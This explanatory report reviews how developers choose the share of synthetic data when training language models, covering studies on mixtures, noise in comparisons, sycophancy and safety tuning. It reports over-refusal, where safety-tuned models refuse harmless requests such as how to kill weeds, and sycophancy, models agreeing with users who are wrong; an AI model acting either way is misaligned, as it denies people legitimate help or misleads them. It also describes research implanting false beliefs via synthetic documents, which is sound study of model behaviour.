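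### A mixture chosen for learnable structure

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested mixtures in further pre-training of a small model. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that a model with limited computing power can learn from data. The researchers build on an estimate from the training losses:

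$$S \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left(\log\frac{1}{P_i(X_i)} - \log\frac{1}{P_M(X_i)}\right)$$

$P_i(X_i)$ is the probability the model assigns to token $X_i$ when the token first appears in training, and $P_M(X_i)$ is the probability it assigns after training ends. Epiplexity is low for repetitive text, because the loss drops almost immediately, and for random noise, because the loss never drops.

One experiment used two copies of GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters. One copy, the generator, wrote text, and the other, the learner, trained on it. The generator received a reward when training on its latest text lowered the learner's loss on a sample of everything the generator had written. The researchers then stopped updating the generator, trained new learners on different mixtures of its output and real web text, and fine-tuned each learner on seven language-understanding tasks from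 the GLUE benchmark. Learners trained on mixtures with 25% or 50% synthetic text had higher average scores than those trained on either source alone.

This is weak evidence about mixtures in general. Purely synthetic training raised the average GLUE score from 73.9 to 76.7, but about 2.2 of those 2.8 points came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical. The original model's score on that task varied widely between runs. Text from an ordinary GPT-2, without the epiplexity reward, also raised the average, to 76.0. When Su and colleagues started from random settings instead of a pre-trained model, epiplexity-guided training gave essentially no improvement.

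### Why fine-tuning may be different

In pre-training, a model has to learn both the language and facts about the world from the mixture. If the synthetic part lacks descriptions of everyday life, the model may never see any. A similar gap does less harm in fine-tuning because the model keeps much of what it learned in pre-training.

The natural data also differs: in pre-training it is broad web text, whereas Ashok and May, and Banerjee and colleagues, added human examples of the targeted task. The closest equivalent in fine-tuning to adding web text is replay, which can preserve general capability and sometimes improve the targeted task. If mixing web text with synthetic data works in pre-training, that is therefore better evidence for replay than for paying annotators to write more examples of the task.

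Conflicting styles may also do more harm in fine-tuning than in pretraining. The first few lines of a long web document usually show its style, so a model can learn to continue in the same style. A user's request often doesn't show whether the answer should resemble the human or the synthetic examples. The model then produces one style or a blend of the two, and a judge may like the result less than either style alone.

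## How practitioners choose the synthetic share

The best synthetic share in the experiments described so far ranged from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the task, the generator and the test, so developers have to find it for each project. Raising the share usually improves the score on the targeted task at first, but it may lower other scores. A practical solution is to set a minimum for each score and use the smallest share that meets all of them.

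### The smallest share that does the job

Let $T(s)$, $G(s)$ and $D(s)$ be a model's scores for the targeted task, general capability and response diversity after training with a synthetic share of $s$. The developer chooses

$$s^* = \min\{\,s : T(s)\ge T_{\min},\;\; G(s)\ge G_{\min},\;\; D(s)\ge D_{\min}\,\}$$

Suppose a company wants its assistant to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. It builds six training sets of 10,000 examples, in which synthetic conversations showing this behaviour replace more and more of the general conversations written by people. It requires at least 66% on the targeted task, 70% on general capability and 0.40 on semantic diversity. Here is an invented set of results:

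| Synthetic share (examples) | Targeted task | General capability | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.0% | 72.0% | 0.46 |
| 5% | 59.4% | 71.8% | 0.46 |
| 10% | 64.8% | 71.6% | 0.45 |
| 20% | 66.2% | 71.2% | 0.43 |
| 40% | 67.4% | 70.4% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 68.2% | 66.0% | 0.31 |

Only the sets with 20% and 40% synthetic data meet all three limits, and the company picks the 20% set. The 80% set scores best on the targeted task but fails the other two limits.

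The smaller share is preferable because limits protect only what the developer measures. Google DeepMind's synthetic conversations sometimes made Gemini 3 Flash worse at using tools, and a team without a test for tool use would not have noticed. But if human examples cost a hundred times as much as synthetic ones, the company might reasonably take 40%. If no share meets all the limits, the company has to change the data or the training method.

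### How much of the difference is noise

The company's choice depends on a gap of 1.4 points between the 10% and 20% sets. If it tests each model on 500 questions, a score near 66% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{500}} \approx 0.021$$

or about 2 points. The difference between two such scores, measured on separate questions, has a standard error of about 3 points, which is twice the gap. To make the gap as large as two standard errors, the company would need about 9,200 questions per model.

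Testing both models on the same questions can make the comparison much more precise. In the example, the 20% model answers 331 questions correctly and the 10% model 324. The uncertainty in that difference depends on how many questions only one model gets right. If there are 61 of these, split 34 to 27, the difference of 7 has a standard error of about $\sqrt{61}$, or 7.8 questions, and could easily be chance. If there are only 9, split 8 to 1, the standard error is 3 and the same difference is fairly good evidence that the 20% model is better. McNemar's test is the standard way to make this comparison.

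Noise also makes it hard to tell whether a model meets the 66% target. Even the 80% model, which scored 68.2%, may have a true score below 66%, because the lower end of its one-sided 95% confidence interval is 64.8%. With 500 questions, the company can rule out the 0% and 5% sets but can't reliably tell which of the others meet the target. It could retest the 10% and 20% models on more questions, or settle for 10% if a true score of 65% would be acceptable.

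### What else changes with the share

"Raising the synthetic share" can mean replacing natural examples or adding synthetic ones to them. To reach a share of $s$ by adding to $n$ natural examples, a developer needs $ns/(1-s)$ synthetic ones. This table compares the two approaches, starting from 10,000 natural examples:

| Synthetic share | Replacing: natural + synthetic | Adding: natural + synthetic |
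|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 + 1,000 | 10,000 + 1,111 |
| 50% | 5,000 + 5,000 | 10,000 + 10,000 |
| 90% | 1,000 + 9,000 | 10,000 + 90,000 |

When synthetic examples replace natural ones, a lower score may come from the synthetic text or from the loss of natural text. Training another model on only the remaining natural examples would help distinguish these causes. If that model also scores badly, the synthetic examples may be harmless, and the training set may have too little natural data.

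When the developer adds synthetic examples instead of replacing natural ones, all the natural data stays in the set, but one pass at a 90% synthetic share takes about ten times as many training steps. Any loss of general capability could then come from the longer training rather than the synthetic data. A developer who already owns 10,000 human examples has little reason to discard 9,000 of them, so scans that add data usually match their situation better. Scans that replace data are more useful to someone deciding what data to buy.

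### Early dose-response studies

Several studies using models that are now very old varied the share of a special kind of data, mostly data aimed at one behaviour rather than data written by a model. They are still useful for seeing how the choice of share can go wrong.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. To reduce it, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on examples in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the right answer. A program filled a template with a claim from a public dataset and an invented user, a professor who agreed or disagreed with the claim. No language model wrote this text, so it isn't synthetic data as defined here. They mixed it with ordinary instruction data and trained for a fixed number of steps, so a larger share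 of the new examples meant less instruction data.

The synthetic share a developer chooses can depend on which test they use. In one test, a user agreed with an absurd sum such as 1 + 1 = 956446. A share of 16% was enough to change the answers of the 62-billion-parameter models considerably, and higher shares made little further difference as long as some instruction data remained. In another test, users gave opinions on questions without a correct answer, such as political ones. Sycophancy on these questions almost always fell as the share rose, and it fell most above 66%. Wei and colleagues therefore recommended five parts synthetic examples to one part instruction data, or 83%.

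At the recommended share, scores on two general benchmarks changed by between −1.6 and +0.6 percentage points. In a control trained for the same number of steps on instruction data alone, they changed by between −3.6 and +0.7 points, so the new examples probably did not cause the small losses.

The sums test has an important weakness because every sum in it was wrong, so a model that disagreed with everything would have scored 100%. Training on both true and false claims makes such indiscriminate disagreement less likely, but only a test with correct sums could rule it out. Wei and colleagues left out correct sums because the models, especially the small ones, could not reliably recognise them.

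In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) kept 20,000 examples from Alpaca and added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers, most of them refusals. These safety examples made up between 0.5% and 9% of the combined set. Almost the whole set was synthetic however many were added, because GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers and another OpenAI model had written Alpaca's.

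Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, or about 2% to 5% of the fine-tuning set, made LLaMA 7B's answers much less harmful. With 2,000, the model treated more than half of 50 harmless test questions as dangerous. These questions, such as how to kill weeds, resembled harmful ones. General benchmarks did not detect this problem. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

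The 2,000-example model would therefore have passed a limit on general capability. The developer needs a separate limit for each side effect the data is likely to cause. For safety data, an obvious side effect is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If so, adding more might have allowed the use of more safety examples, just as training on clear requests can teach a model when not to ask for clarification.

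### Changing when the model sees the data

A developer can also change the order of training. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, trained LLaMA models on specialised data for mathematics and programming and on general conversations between users and ChatGPT. Models wrote most of the answers in all three, so this experiment also varied the share of specialised data rather than the share of synthetic data. The table shows results for the 33-billion-parameter model. The first two scores are percentages, and MT-Bench is out of 10.

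| Training | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything mixed together | 56.7 | 18.9 | 6.07 |
| Specialised data, then general data | 44.2 | 24.4 | 6.43 |
| Specialised data, then general data with 1/256 of the specialised data | 56.4 | 25.0 | 6.73 |

When trained on all the data at once, the model did well at mathematics but worse in conversation. Training on the general data last improved conversation but reduced the model's mathematical ability. Repeating one in 256 of the specialised examples during the second stage recovered nearly all of the loss, similar to Bethune and colleagues' result with 1% replay. However, the 7-billion-parameter model recovered only partly, scoring 32.6 in mathematics without the repeated examples, 41.9 with them and 47.5 when all the data was mixed.

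Dong and colleagues also kept all the specialised data and varied the amount of general data, using from 1/256 of the general data to all of it. Mathematics scores hardly changed across this 256-fold range in the ratio. Programming scores changed more, perhaps because some of the conversations contained code. They conclude that the amount of each kind of data matters more than the ratio. Developers should therefore record the number of synthetic examples as well as their share.

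### Two safety scans from 2026

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, 2026) varied the share of general data while training a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. Every training set had the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers, plus enough general data to make up 10% to 60% of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points. The largest set was therefore 2.25 times the size of the smallest, and the model trained on it for correspondingly longer.

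With 10% general data, the model refused 11 of 34 harmless requests. It refused 3 at 40%, 2 at 50% and 4 at 60%. The model refused all 16 harmful requests at general shares up to 30%, and 14 or 15 at higher shares. Menezes and colleagues recommend a general share of about 40%.

The improvement between 10% and 50% is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. The rise at 60% is only two answers. Even if those were the only two answers that changed, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.5. Menezes and colleagues had also trained an earlier model on nearly the same mixture as the 50% run (48.3% general data). It refused 4 of the 34 harmless requests, while the 50% run refused 2, so two nearly identical mixtures differed by as much as the 50% and 60% runs did. They trained only one model at each share and acknowledge that the rise could be noise.

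They later tested the earlier model on 184 harmless requests, and it refused 9.2% of them (95% confidence interval 5.8% to 14.3%). That interval covers nearly the whole difference between the 50% and 60% runs. Finding the best share to within a few points would take more requests and repeated training runs.

The content of the added data can matter far more than its share. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks, including mathematics and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. They took the safety examples from two public datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis, either at random or with a selection method of their own. The table gives the average percentage of harmful test requests that drew an unsafe answer:

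| Added safety data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, selected | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Llama's rate of unsafe answers ranged from 4.3% to 59.2% at the same ratio of 1 to 100. A developer who tried only random BeaverTails examples would conclude that safety data does harm.

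The selection method is meant to select examples that teach a model something it doesn't already do. It uses the model's activations to score how much an answer resembles a refusal. For each harmful request, it subtracts the score of the model's own answer from the score of the recommended answer, and keeps the examples with the largest differences. It considers only recommended answers that are refusals, which accounts for much of its advantage over random selection. Another method that kept only refusals, but spread them evenly over types of harm, lowered Llama's rate with BeaverTails to 27.9%.

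Zhang and colleagues then varied the ratio for models trained on GSM8K. Gains in safety generally came with more over-refusal, as in Bianchi and colleagues' study. Adding more examples doesn't make up for choosing them poorly. More random BeaverTails examples made the models less safe, and more Aegis examples sometimes did too, after an initial improvement.

### A proposed limit of 20%

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, propose general thresholds. They consider synthetic shares of up to 20% safe and shares above 30% harmful. They fine-tuned Pythia models, an old family with up to 12 billion parameters, on human-made training data for five tasks. Each fine-tuned model then wrote new examples of the same tasks, which replaced between 10% and 50% of the human data in a second round of fine-tuning. These are the scores for the 6.9-billion-parameter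 model:

| Task | 0% synthetic | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 58.3 | 57.1 | 54.2 | 49.1 |
| Mathematics | 24.1 | 22.8 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Factual questions | 36.7 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Reading | 68.2 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 60.3 |
| Programming | 18.9 | 17.6 | 14.7 | 10.4 |

The generator was an earlier version of the student, and nobody filtered its output. It solved only 24% of the mathematics test problems. If it did no better on problems it had made up, about 23% of the training solutions at a 30% synthetic share were wrong. The experiment measures how much of its own unfiltered output a weak model can tolerate, so it doesn't give a limit for filtered answers from a stronger teacher. Ashok and May replaced up to 90% of their human examples with a stronger model's output and saw only slight losses on almost all their datasets.

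The paper's numbers also raise doubts. Du and colleagues write that scores stay within 3% of the baseline at a 20% synthetic share, but in their table mathematics scores fall by 5% of their starting value and programming scores by 7%. Their formula for the safe share of a model with $N$ parameters is $12\% + 3.5\% \times \log_{10}(N/10^9)$. This gives about 16% for 12 billion parameters, but they report 27% in the text.

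Du and colleagues propose a rise in calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, as an early warning, but another inconsistency undermines this proposal. They report that at a 30% share, calibration error rose from 0.08 to 0.14 while accuracy in mathematics barely moved, from 24.1% to 23.8%. But their main results put accuracy at 19.3% for the same model, task, share and round of training. If that figure is right, accuracy had already fallen by a fifth, so the rise in calibration error did not come early enough to be a warning.

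Their account of earlier work is also unreliable. They describe Shumailov and colleagues' research on model collapse as a study of image generators trained without any outside data, but it also covered a language model and included runs that kept some of the original text. They cite *Self-Instruct* as a success with about 10% synthetic data, but its training set was almost entirely synthetic. This weakens the support for the claim that successful systems stay below 20%.

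### When the aim calls for a different ratio

Two teams with the same synthetic documents can have good reasons to choose different shares. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They wanted the model to treat each fact as ordinary knowledge and use it where relevant, such as when writing code for a smart oven, but not to bring it up elsewhere.

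For each fact they taught the model, Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 samples of web text, a synthetic share of 50% by document count. They also put a marker at the start of each synthetic document and left it out of the loss, so that the model would associate the content with the marker but not learn to write the marker. They report that without these steps, the model was too likely to mention the fact in response to unrelated questions.

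Other safety researchers have the opposite problem. They teach a model a fact to see how it affects the model's behaviour in a test, but the model may ignore the fact while working on a task, even if it can recall it when asked. To make the fact more prominent, these researchers leave out the marker. They sometimes also leave out the web text, which raises the synthetic share to 100%. Slocum and colleagues treat a fact's intrusion on other subjects as a fault, but these experiments can depend on it.

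After training on the documents, some models give answers that begin normally but end in random text. This happens in about 2% to 10% of cases for gpt-oss-120b and almost never for Kimi K2.5. Some of the models also score lower on tests of instruction following and knowledge. The documents aren't formatted as conversations, so the model may lose the ability to end its turn. Web text isn't formatted that way either, so adding it back to the training data might not fix the endings. General conversations seem more likely to fix them, because they include examples of how to end a turn.

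The first team's selection rule limits how often the fact can appear in unrelated answers. The second team instead sets a minimum for how often the model acts on the fact, and may accept a loss of general capability in a model that will never reach users.

### Running the search

A developer should write down the limits before training, including one for each side effect the synthetic data could plausibly cause. Training on refusals calls for tests with harmless requests that look harmful, and training on a fact calls for questions about other subjects. The developer also has to decide whether to keep the total size, the natural data or the synthetic data fixed as the share changes.

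The first runs can use a small model or a short training schedule, with synthetic shares such as 0%, 2%, 5%, 15%, 40% and 80%. These are closer together at the low end because small amounts of synthetic data had clear effects in several of these studies. The 0% model should train for as many steps as the others, as in Wei and colleagues' control, so that the developer can distinguish the effect of the synthetic data from that of further training.

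The developer then needs to train at least three times at each share close to a limit, using different random seeds, to see how much scores vary by chance in training. Repeated runs can't make up for a small or unrepresentative set of test questions, so the developer may also need more questions.

Picking the best of several scores also makes the winner look better than it is. If six models all had a true score of 66% and the developer tested each on a different set of 500 questions, the highest of the six scores would average about 68.7%. The developer should therefore choose the synthetic share using one set of questions and confirm the choice on a separate set.

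These tests have to use answers the model writes itself. Before their scan, Menezes and colleagues tried to teach refusals with DPO. In one attempt, the model picked out the preferred answer in nearly 100% of the training pairs but refused none of 16 harmful test requests. In another test, their judge model, Claude, declined to score two of the six safety questions. The average then covered only four questions, with no sign that two were missing, so the developer should also count missing scores.

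During training, a rise in the share of answers that stop mid-sentence can be an early warning, and scanning for recurring patterns can reveal habits that the benchmarks miss. Calibration error may be worth tracking where answers are clearly right or wrong, but Du and colleagues' results are weak evidence that it rises before accuracy falls.

The last step is to test the chosen mixture at full scale, because a small model can react differently from a large one. After the same training, Wei and colleagues' larger models rejected absurd sums, but their 8-billion-parameter model agreed with every sum.

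The right synthetic share also depends on the size of the dataset. A 20% share is 2,000 synthetic examples in a pilot set of 10,000, but 100,000 in a full set of 500,000. If the model needs only about 2,000 examples to learn the behaviour, keeping the share at 20% could cause far more over-specialisation than the pilot did. Keeping the number at 2,000 would cut the share to 0.4%, and the model might not learn the behaviour from so few examples among so much other data. A developer with the budget should test both shares at full scale, along with one in between.
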